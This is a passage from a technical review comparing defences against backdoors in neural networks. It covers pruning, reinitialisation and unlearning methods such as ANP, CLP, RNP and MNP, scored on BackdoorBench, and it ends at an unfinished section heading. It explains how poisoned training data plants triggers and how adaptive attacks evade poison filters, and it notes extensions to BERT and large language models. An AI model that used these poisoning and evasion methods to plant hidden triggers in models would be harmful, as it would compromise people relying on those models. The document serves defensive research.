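# Unlearning-based backdoor defences compared with pruning, reinitialisation and other approaches

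## What a backdoor is and how its removal is scored

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored network performs about as well as a sound one on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. In image classification, the usual test case, it assigns the image to a target class whatever the image shows. Researchers first described the attack in 2017 and have been proposing defences ever since. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how the field tests these defences, analysed 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

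Nearly 60% of those defences work on an already trained model. Pruning defences switch off the neurons, channels or weights that seem to carry the backdoor. Reinitialisation sets selected weights to zero or to random values so that the network can relearn them. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data. The fourth category, "unlearning", covers three quite different procedures.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

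Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They took a system that finds US traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to its training data, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on each sign, labelled these copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

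Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its error on labelled examples, which is enough to create a backdoor when some of those examples are poisoned. The poisoned stop signs differ from the others only in having a yellow square, so only the square can account for their "speed limit" label. The network learns to treat the square as evidence for "speed limit" that outweighs everything else in the picture. A user who tests the finished model on held-out photographs will find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the square.

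A backdoor attack can work by poisoning only a tiny share of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 samples. Around 50 poisoned samples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

In the last convolutional layer of one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. This makes pruning look promising, because if a few neurons only detect the trigger, a defender can switch them off with little effect on how the network classifies clean images.

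### What the defender has to work with

The defender in most of this literature has received a trained model from someone else, perhaps from an online repository or from a company paid to do the training. They hold all the weights and can change them. They do not have the poisoned samples, and they do not know what the trigger looks like, which class is the target, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. They do have a small set of images that they trust to be clean, usually about 1 to 5% of the size of the training set. Abad and colleagues call such a clean holdout set a standard assumption. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, this means 500 to 2,500 images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) give fine-tuning defences the full 5% in *BackdoorBench*, the field's common test bed.

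A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot measure how often it works, so they have to decide when to stop by watching performance on clean images. For example, two of the pruning defences in the *Supplementary Material* of *BackdoorBench*, published with the benchmark's first version in 2022, choose how many neurons to remove by allowing clean accuracy to fall by up to a tenth of its starting value.

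Weaker attackers can only add poisoned samples to the training data, while stronger ones control the whole training process and can shape the trigger and the weights together. A minority of defences also assume a stronger defender, who controls training and therefore has the poisoned data but does not know which samples are poisoned.

### The attacks that recur

Ten attacks appear often in comparisons of defences. The BadNets attack pastes the same small patch in the same place on every poisoned image. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image; the BackdoorBench version uses a picture of Hello Kitty.

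*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp as its trigger, the same for every image, instead of adding a pattern. The attacker controls training and also teaches the network to ignore other warps. Without this step, the networks learned pixel-level artefacts rather than the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs triggers, easily exposed them. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents Refool, an attack that disguises its trigger as a natural reflection in the picture.

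The literature calls most of these triggers "invisible", but the word often seems to mean little more than that the trigger is spread thinly over the image. Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell triggered images from genuine ones. The testers were fooled by 38.6% of the WaNet images, but by only 2.3% of the Refool images and 1.4% of the Blended ones. Plain patches fooled them more often than Refool or Blended did, at 8.7%. Nguyen and Tran invented WaNet, so the test is not independent, but the gap is large.

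Two attacks make the trigger depend on the image. In Input-Aware, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network alongside the classifier to generate a separate pattern for each picture. A pattern made for one picture mostly fails on another. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time with matching patterns, while the classifier still gave the right answer for 88.2% of images that carried a pattern made for a different image. ISSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, needs no control over training. It uses a network built for hiding messages in pictures to encode a short string as faint noise, and the noise differs from image to image. (BackdoorBench lists this attack as SSBA.)

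Li and colleagues argued that earlier defences succeeded because the trigger was the same in every poisoned image, so a defender could search for one pattern that flips any image to the target class. They suspected that pruning had also benefited from this, since a network may need only a few separate neurons to encode a simple fixed pattern. The neurons that Gu's team found fit this conjecture reasonably well, since the team's trigger was a yellow square.

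All the attacks so far except Refool change the labels of the poisoned samples, so someone inspecting the training set might notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label attacks avoid this by leaving the labels correct. *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern only to images that already belong to the target class. The content of those images already supports their label, so the network relies less on the wave and the attacker has to poison more images. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the attack's success dropped quickly when less than a fifth of the target class was poisoned. Narcissus addresses this weakness by using a substitute model to optimise a faint noise pattern until it indicates the target class more strongly than the content of the images does. Abad and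 colleagues consider clean-label attacks the more realistic threat, and found that the vast majority of defence papers never test against them.

Several defences filter the training data by looking for a cluster of poisoned samples, because in most backdoored networks the internal representations of these samples are separate from those of the target class's clean samples. The remaining two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, are designed to break up that cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Both attacks leave the true labels on some of the triggered images, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the picture. The training images also carry weakened and varied forms of the trigger, and the attacker uses the full-strength one only against the finished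 model. Adap-Blend's trigger is a blended picture, and Adap-Patch's is a set of patches. SPECTRE, the strongest of the filters the paper tested, caught at least 96% of the poisoned samples from each of six older attacks, but only 6.9% of Adap-Blend's and none of Adap-Patch's. Adap-Blend evades detection at the expense of a weaker backdoor, which worked 76.5% of the time before any defence, against 89.0% for plain Blended.

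| Attack | Visibility of trigger | Same trigger for every image? | Labels of poisoned samples | Attacker runs training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible | Yes | Changed | No |
| Blended | Faint | Yes | Changed | No |
| WaNet | Barely visible | One warp, but the altered pixels depend on the image | Changed | Yes |
| Input-Aware | Visible | No | Changed | Yes |
| ISSBA | Invisible | No | Changed | No |
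| Refool | Faint | Reflections vary | Unchanged | No |
| SIG | Faint | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| Narcissus | Faint | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| Adap-Blend | Faint | Varies in training, fixed in use | Changed for about half | No |
| Adap-Patch | Visible | Varies in training, fixed in use | Changed for about a third | No |

### Three procedures under one name

Papers on backdoor removal use "unlearning" for at least three operations, and a reader who confuses them will misread the comparisons. In what follows, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ is its output on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training lowers. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with $\eta$ setting the step size: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$.

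**Clean unlearning** reverses the sign and climbs instead, on clean images:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y).$$

This ruins the network's ability to classify ordinary pictures, but the defender does not intend to deploy the ruined copy, and uses it only to work out which neurons or weights belong to the backdoor and which to the ordinary task before pruning or resetting any. This diagnosis needs only the small clean set.

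**Poison unlearning** uses gradient ascent in the same way, but on triggered images $\hat{x}$ that carry the attacker's label $t$, raising $L(f_\theta(\hat{x}), t)$. This repairs the model by directly weakening the link between the trigger and the target class, but the triggered images are difficult to obtain. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence that works during training, isolates samples whose loss falls unusually fast in the early rounds and later maximises the loss on them. Its success depends on those samples being poisoned. In one test by Wu and colleagues with a clean-label attack, all 500 samples that ABL isolated were poisoned when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, but none were when the attacker had poisoned 5%.

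**Adversarial unlearning** does not climb at all, as far as the weights are concerned. The defender searches for a small change $\delta$ to the images that makes the network err, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and then trains the network to give correct labels in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the change $\delta$ small. In I-BAU, the best-known method of this type, a single $\delta$ has to work on all the images, as a fixed trigger would. This method also needs only the clean set. In one article, Wu and colleagues describe both ABL and I-BAU as unlearning samples, although ABL raises the error on its samples and I-BAU lowers it.

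### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and DER

Researchers score a backdoor defence by measuring two rates on the model before and after applying it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. A good defence brings ASR close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

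BackdoorBench also combines the two into the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which it adopted from an earlier paper on fine-tuning:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \max(a, 0) - \max(c, 0)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the fall in ASR and $c$ the fall in clean accuracy after the defence is applied, both as fractions. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because of the two maxima, a defence gets no credit for improving clean accuracy and no extra penalty for making the backdoor stronger.

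The results of Qi and colleagues supply figures for an example, though they do not compute DER themselves. One of the filters they tested, Spectral Signatures, deletes suspicious samples from the training set, after which the defender retrains. Against Input-Aware it cut ASR from 97.5% to 72.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.1%. The falls are 0.251 and 0.057, so

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.251 - 0.057) = 0.597.$$

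Against BadNets, the same filter reduced ASR from 99.9% to 1.3% and accuracy by 0.1 points, for a DER of 0.99. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so 0.597 is a poor result, with the trigger still working nearly three times out of four. DER also gives a one-point loss of accuracy the same weight as a one-point drop in ASR, which is debatable.

Neither ASR nor DER measures whether the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. If it classifies the stop sign with the yellow square as a warning sign, the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. Robust accuracy and ASR add up to at most 1, and the shortfall is the share of triggered inputs that receive neither their true label nor the attacker's target label. In their tests the shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10,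 which has ten classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They attribute this to the number of wrong labels available.

### BackdoorBench as a common test bed

Defence papers tend to use different attacks, datasets and settings, so their headline figures are rarely comparable. BackdoorBench runs many methods in one codebase under one protocol. An earlier text by Wu and colleagues counts 16 attacks and 27 defences, while the July 2024 version and their August 2025 journal version both count 20 attacks and 32 defences. All three report the same 11,492 evaluations, so the additions to the codebase did not enlarge the comparison.

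That comparison tests 16 defences against 12 attacks. It covers four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the GTSRB set of German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet) and four network architectures (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer). The attacker poisons 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 10% of the training data. A complete grid would have 15,360 combinations, so about a quarter are missing.

Testing several poisoning ratios was worthwhile because more poison does not always make a backdoor harder to remove. After plain fine-tuning, the remaining ASR tended to rise with the poisoning ratio and then fall sharply. Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on one attack on CIFAR-10. At 5% poison, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and the larger weight changes also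 disrupted the backdoor.

In the benchmark, Wu and colleagues run each defence with the settings its original paper recommends, rather than tuning it to each attack. Where a paper recommends none, they look for values that reproduce its published results and use those throughout. They argue that a real defender has no rule for choosing better settings, and that sensitivity to settings is itself a weakness worth measuring. A low score may therefore be due to poor settings as much as to a flawed method.

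Results can also vary with the random seed, and the 2022 results came from only one. When Wu and colleagues repeated part of the work with five seeds, most curves barely changed, but two defences were inconsistent. ABL's results varied widely when little of the training data was poisoned. Depending on the seed, Neural Cleanse either detected the backdoor and cut ASR steeply or missed it and left ASR high.

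## Pruning suspicious neurons, with and without unlearning

Gu's team could identify the neurons that detect the yellow square because they had the trigger. Anyone who has it can run the same images through a network, with and without the trigger added, and see which neurons respond differently. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call the size of this difference the trigger-activated change. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), pruning the neurons with the largest change removed the backdoors planted by ten established attacks, and the networks still performed well on clean images.

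A defender without the trigger cannot measure this change and needs a substitute measure. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed four that later work has borrowed from heavily. Fine-Pruning selects neurons that stay dormant on clean images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) selects neurons that cause errors when their weights change slightly. Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) selects neurons that can amplify small changes in the input, and needs no data. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) first ruins a copy of the network by clean unlearning, then selects the parts that hinder its repair.

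In these papers, pruning a "neuron" or a "channel" nearly always means switching off a whole filter. Convolutional layers are made up of filters, each a block of weights that scans the image for one pattern and produces one output map, or channel.

### Fine-Pruning: neurons that clean images leave dormant

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoor occupies spare capacity in the network. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and prunes the neurons in order, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on the clean images falls below a preset level.

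Pruning went through roughly three phases. The defender first pruned neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which had no effect. Pruning neurons that only the trigger activated then made the attack success rate collapse. Finally, the defender pruned neurons that clean inputs activated, and clean accuracy began to fall.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored models, a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. They had to prune 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons before the backdoors stopped working. Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by about four points cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

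They then showed that an attacker who expects pruning can defeat it by training the network so that clean and triggered inputs rely on the same neurons. With this attack, the backdoor in the face recogniser survived until clean accuracy was below 23%. Reducing the attack success rate on the speech recogniser to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of four.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to fine-tune the pruned network on clean data. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable against an ordinary backdoor. It cut the ASR to 0% for faces, but left it at 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs. They argue that it fails because clean inputs barely activate the backdoor's neurons, so the gradient hardly changes their weights. Pruning removes those neurons. If the attacker has instead put the clean and backdoor behaviours in the same neurons, clean inputs activate them and fine-tuning can change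 their weights. Against the ordinary backdoors, pruning followed by fine-tuning left an ASR of 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 28.8% for traffic signs. Any wrong label counts as a success in the traffic-sign attack, so its ASR is harder to reduce.

### ANP: neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a way to set off a backdoor without its trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, with every $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and searched for the values that most increased the loss on clean images. For the same $\epsilon$, backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones, and most of their wrong answers were the target class. They attribute this to backdoor neurons, which barely activate on clean images but can activate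 when their weights and biases are enlarged.

Class imbalance did not explain the backdoored network's sensitivity to the perturbations. BadNets poisoning had left the target class with 7,250 training images and every other class with 4,750, which might by itself have made the network favour the target class. But when Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, it was about as robust to the perturbations as an ordinary clean network.

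ANP uses this sensitivity to decide what to prune. It gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which scales that neuron's weights, and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Bigl[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\bigl((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\bigr) \Bigr].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's value, and $L$ is the average loss on the clean images. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second penalises errors under the worst perturbation, and lowering a neuron's mask value limits how far a perturbation can amplify it. The coefficient $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

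All mask values start at 1. In each round the defender draws a random perturbation, takes one gradient step to make it more harmful, and takes one step on the mask to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds they prune every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2. They do no fine-tuning, so the surviving weights keep their original values. A ResNet-18, the convolutional network in most of these experiments, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons in this sense, so ANP learns few numbers and can work with few images.

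With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set), ANP reduced the ASR of six attacks to between 0.3% and 4.0% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 21%. Plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate removed backdoors almost as well as ANP, leaving an average ASR of 3%, but it lowered accuracy by 7 points. With only 50 clean images, ANP still kept the ASR below 6% for every attack, though accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points.

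Searching more thoroughly for the worst perturbation can make ANP less effective. Wu and Wang tested it against the Blended attack with $\epsilon$ set to 0.4. With one gradient step per round, ANP pruned 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.5%. With ten steps, it pruned 296 neurons and left an ASR of 31.3%. They suggest that a strong enough perturbation makes many innocent neurons look sensitive too, so sensitivity no longer separates them from the backdoor neurons.

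### CLP: channels that can amplify a small change

A trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that produced it. Zheng and colleagues therefore reasoned that a channel detecting the trigger should have a large Lipschitz constant.

The exact constant is hard to compute, so CLP uses an upper bound. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ it is

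$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)}),$$

where $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the input image to the channel's output, $w_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of an earlier layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so a comparison within the layer needs only the channels' own weights. CLP reshapes each channel's weights into a matrix $W_k^{(l)}$ and prunes the channel if

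$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) > \mu^{(l)} + u\, s^{(l)},$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these norms across the layer. In practice, then, CLP removes channels whose weights are unusually large for their layer. The only setting is $u$, which Zheng and colleagues put at 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, CLP cut the average ASR of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. It took 2.9 seconds on a CPU, while the other defences took 12 to 26 seconds on a GPU. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9%. The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because three of the CIFAR-10 results for Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a fine-tuning defence, match ANP's to two decimal places in both ASR and accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

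Because CLP uses only the weights, it cannot check whether a channel with large weights also matters for clean images. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) criticises it for ignoring data that could expose the backdoor's behaviour.

### RNP: unlearning before pruning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) added clean unlearning to pruning. Its method, RNP, needs a small set of clean images (500 in the main experiments), which it uses twice.

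1. Unlearn. Starting from the backdoored weights $\theta$, the defender raises the loss on the clean images by gradient ascent on every weight. They stop when accuracy on those images has fallen to the level of guessing, 10% for CIFAR-10, which usually takes 5 to 15 passes through the images. Call the resulting weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Recover. The defender now freezes $\hat\theta$ and gives each filter a mask value, which starts at 1 and has to stay between 0 and 1. They adjust only these values, to lower the loss on the same images:

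$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \sum_i L\bigl(f(x_i;\, m \odot \hat\theta),\, y_i\bigr).$$

3. Prune. The defender throws away the ruined weights $\hat\theta$ and returns to the original $\theta$. They set a filter to zero if its mask value ended below a threshold. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7.

The paper describes unlearning as "neuron-level", meaning that every individual weight can change, and recovery as "filter-level", meaning that each filter has only one adjustable value. This difference is necessary because if recovery could also change every weight, it would reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues tried all four combinations of neuron-level and filter-level steps, and only neuron-level unlearning followed by filter-level recovery erased the backdoor features throughout the network.

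To explain why the backdoor's filters end up with low mask values, Li and colleagues argue that unlearning on clean images destroys mainly clean features and leaves the backdoor nearly intact. They say the network then reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how the mask works. The mask can only turn filters down, so a filter that is useful to the network should keep a high value.

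Another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation. After unlearning, the network assigns clean images to the attacker's target class, so reliably that they could identify that class correctly every time for all ten attacks they checked. If the network's main mistake is to assign every image to that class, the quickest way to regain accuracy by adjusting only the strength of each filter is to turn down the filters that push towards the class, and these are the backdoor's. On this reading, RNP works much like ANP, since both make clean images set off the backdoor and then learn which filters to turn down to stop it.

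RNP needs both unlearning and recovery. When Li and colleagues skipped unlearning and only learned the mask, the ASR stayed above 90% for all five attacks they tested. When they skipped recovery and pruned straight from the unlearned network, the ASR fell below 8%, but clean accuracy was only 12% to 41%. Replacing gradient ascent with training towards wrong labels also weakened the defence, leaving the Input-Aware attack with an ASR of 76%, compared with 15% for RNP.

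One proposal for defending without a recovery step is to prune the neurons that change least during unlearning, because only clean neurons are expected to change. A later family of defences does the opposite and resets the weights that change most.

#### RNP's results against ANP and other baselines

The main comparison covers 12 attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and five on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Every defence had the same 500 clean images. The figures are percentages averaged over the attacks.

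| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet-12 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.34 | 93.54 | 93.89 | 88.98 |
| Fine-Pruning | 56.45 | 85.75 | 91.17 | 81.48 |
| I-BAU | 21.77 | 88.07 | 22.41 | 82.49 |
| NAD | 13.65 | 88.10 | 20.55 | 82.72 |
| ANP | 14.25 | 90.64 | 18.43 | 72.91 |
| RNP | 5.03 | 92.18 | 8.87 | 85.91 |

RNP left a lower ASR than ANP for nine of the 12 CIFAR-10 attacks, but one attack, FC, accounts for most of the difference in their averages. FC optimises its poisoned images so that their internal features resemble those of clean ones. Its ASR was 74.8% after ANP and 1.8% after RNP. Over the other 11 attacks, ANP averages 8.7% and RNP 5.3%. RNP did worse than ANP against Input-Aware, leaving an ASR of 15.2% compared with 9.2%.

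RNP also pruned fewer filters than ANP, removing 41 for BadNets where ANP removed 94. Across the 12 attacks, RNP removed between 28 and 155 filters, at most about 3% of the network, whereas Fine-Pruning had to remove at least two-thirds of a layer.

The best evidence that unlearning itself helps comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to the unlearned network. Across the ten attacks with figures for both versions, the average ASR was 50% after ordinary Fine-Pruning and 4% when unlearning came first. Average clean accuracy was also higher with unlearning, at 91% instead of 86%. Fine-Pruning's rule for choosing neurons was the oldest and crudest of the four, so most of the improvement presumably came from unlearning.

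More clean data can make RNP worse. Against Input-Aware and an older clean-label attack, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the clean set grew to 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that these attacks' triggers, which cover the whole image, are easy to confuse with clean features. Unlearning for too long also reduces accuracy.

Both methods perform poorly when few training images are poisoned. With 500 poisoned BadNets images out of 50,000, RNP left an ASR of 5.3% and a clean accuracy of 84.8%, while ANP left 75.8% and 59.4%. With 250 poisoned images, both methods reduced the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy fell to 56% for RNP and 14% for ANP. Li and colleagues conjecture that a backdoor is harder to distinguish from clean neurons when less of the data is poisoned. RNP also lowered accuracy by about 8 to 12 points on EfficientNet-B0, a compact architecture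 with fewer spare filters.

Later work has extended the method beyond images. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) uses RNP-style pruning with the same threshold range, and applies it to text classifiers by placing the mask on the normalisation layers of the language model BERT. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) prunes large language models, again without access to the trigger.

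### Filters that serve both tasks

All these methods assume that backdoor neurons and clean neurons are distinct, and that some measurement can tell them apart. Liu and colleagues had already built an attack that deliberately broke this assumption. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that the assumption also fails for ordinary attacks. They removed filters one at a time from networks with six common backdoors and measured how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. Many filters affected only one of these losses, and some affected neither, but removing certain "hybrid" filters raised both.

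They also noticed a pattern in the size of the weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do little, so a filter's size roughly tracks its usefulness. Backdoor and hybrid filters were mostly larger than their contribution to clean accuracy would explain, because they also carry the weights that serve the trigger. Their method, Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP), learns a mask $m$ by solving

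$$\min_m \Bigl[ L(m \odot \theta) + \lambda \sum_k \|\theta_k\|_2\, m_k \Bigr],$$

where $\theta_k$ is the weights of filter $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large filter survives only if clean accuracy needs it.

This was enough for BadNets and WaNet but did not fully remove DFST and LIRA, more advanced attacks whose backdoor filters can be small. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore run clean unlearning first, with an added penalty on large weights, so that clean filters shrink and the backdoor filters stand out. A second mask, whose values can range from 1 to 2, instead marks filters that clean accuracy depends on. MNP adds the two masks and prunes the filters with the lowest totals, so it is less likely to prune a hybrid filter that is important for clean images.

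They argue that unlearning helps because it weakens most clean neurons and also exposes the filters that contribute less to the backdoor, while ANP's perturbation amplifies only the few that contribute most.

In their own comparison, with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images, MNP left an average ASR of 4.0%, against 14.3% for ANP, 21.4% for CLP and 60.2% for Fine-Pruning. The paper gives RNP's average as 7.6%, but the ten individual results average 5.8%, so MNP's lead over RNP is smaller than reported. CLP averaged 4.1% on seven attacks, most of which Zheng and colleagues had also tested, but left between 59 and 66% on FC, DFST and LIRA. It seems to miss backdoors that do not need unusually large weights.

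Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that the neurons chosen by these methods, including those that use unlearning, often match poorly with the neurons that have the largest trigger-activated change. A defence can still succeed with an imprecise list, but it has to prune more clean neurons to be sure of catching the backdoored ones.

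### Choosing a threshold without knowing the ASR

Each method ranks the neurons, and the defender still has to decide where to stop.

| Method | Sign of a backdoor neuron | Clean images in its own tests | Where pruning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Dormant on clean images | A validation set | When clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount |
| ANP | Causes errors when its weights change slightly | 50 to 5,000 | At mask value 0.2 |
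| CLP | Weights unusually large for its layer | None | At $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean |
| RNP | Hinders recovery after clean unlearning | 250 to 5,000 | At a mask value from 0.4 to 0.7 |
| MNP | Weights larger than its clean use explains | 50 to 2,500 | After 30 filters |

Pruning should stop when the attack success rate collapses, but the defender cannot see when that happens. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 and instead accepted a fixed loss of clean accuracy. Researchers still use this rule. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which studies spiking neural networks, stops pruning at a four-point loss.

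How much the choice matters is clear from RNP's results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the network started with a clean accuracy of 93.4%.

| Threshold | Filters pruned | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 93.39 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 92.84 | 95.5 |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.80 | 81 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 92.22 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 91.17 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 178 | 86.92 | 0 |

The recommended thresholds run from 0.4 to 0.7, but only the top of that range worked here. Between 0.65 and 0.7, the ASR fell from 81% to almost zero, while clean accuracy, the only figure a defender can measure, fell by 0.6 points. Li and colleagues say they prune until accuracy has dropped by about two points. Among the thresholds in the table, following this rule would mean choosing 0.7, which removes the backdoor. A defender who accepted only a one-point drop would have stopped at 0.65, unknowingly leaving the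 backdoor largely intact.

Wu and Wang addressed this by fixing the threshold in advance. They found that the right fraction of neurons to prune varied between architectures, but that any mask threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 worked against BadNets on all four they tried. They suggest that a defender tune the remaining settings on a known attack, such as BadNets, in the hope that they carry over. $\alpha = 0.2$ carried over to Blended, but they had to halve the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ for the compact MobileNet-V2.

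Benchmark figures for ANP can hide this difficulty. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) note that their ANP figures from BackdoorBench's pipeline rely on a threshold chosen by its attack success rate (ASR) on the test set, which they call an oracle. They also ran ANP on never-poisoned twins, networks trained by the same recipe with almost no poison and no working backdoor. ANP lowered the twins' clean accuracy by 2.49 points with the oracle threshold and by 6.44 points with a rule that did not use the ASR. Many comparisons probably overstate ANP's performance for this reason. Li and colleagues likewise tuned Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP to perform as well as possible against the different attacks.

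CLP avoids the question by looking for statistical outliers, but it still requires a choice of $u$. Zheng and colleagues found that values of 3 to 4 worked well on most architectures, while the best value for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was about 9. The safe range also depended on the attack. It was 3 to 5 for Blended and narrowest for a clean-label attack. MNP's fixed count of 30 filters is similarly risky, since RNP had to remove between 28 and 155 depending on the attack.

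A defender can estimate the attack success rate with an artificial trigger. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) synthesises triggers and trains a reinforcement-learning agent to decide which neurons to prune, but the defender still has to choose how much loss of clean accuracy to allow.

In some networks, no pruning threshold may work. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Fine-Pruning on object detectors with thresholds from 10 to 90%. The ASR fell only because the detector's overall performance had collapsed, and for one type of attack it rose as the threshold increased.

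## Resetting the weights that unlearning changes most

RNP makes a copy of the network unlearn clean data, then repairs the copy to find out which filters to prune. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), which skips the repair. TSBD measures how far each weight moved during unlearning, sets the weights that moved most to zero in the original network, and fine-tunes that network on clean data. Unlike a pruned filter, which stays off, a zeroed weight can take a new value during fine-tuning.

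### Which neurons change during unlearning

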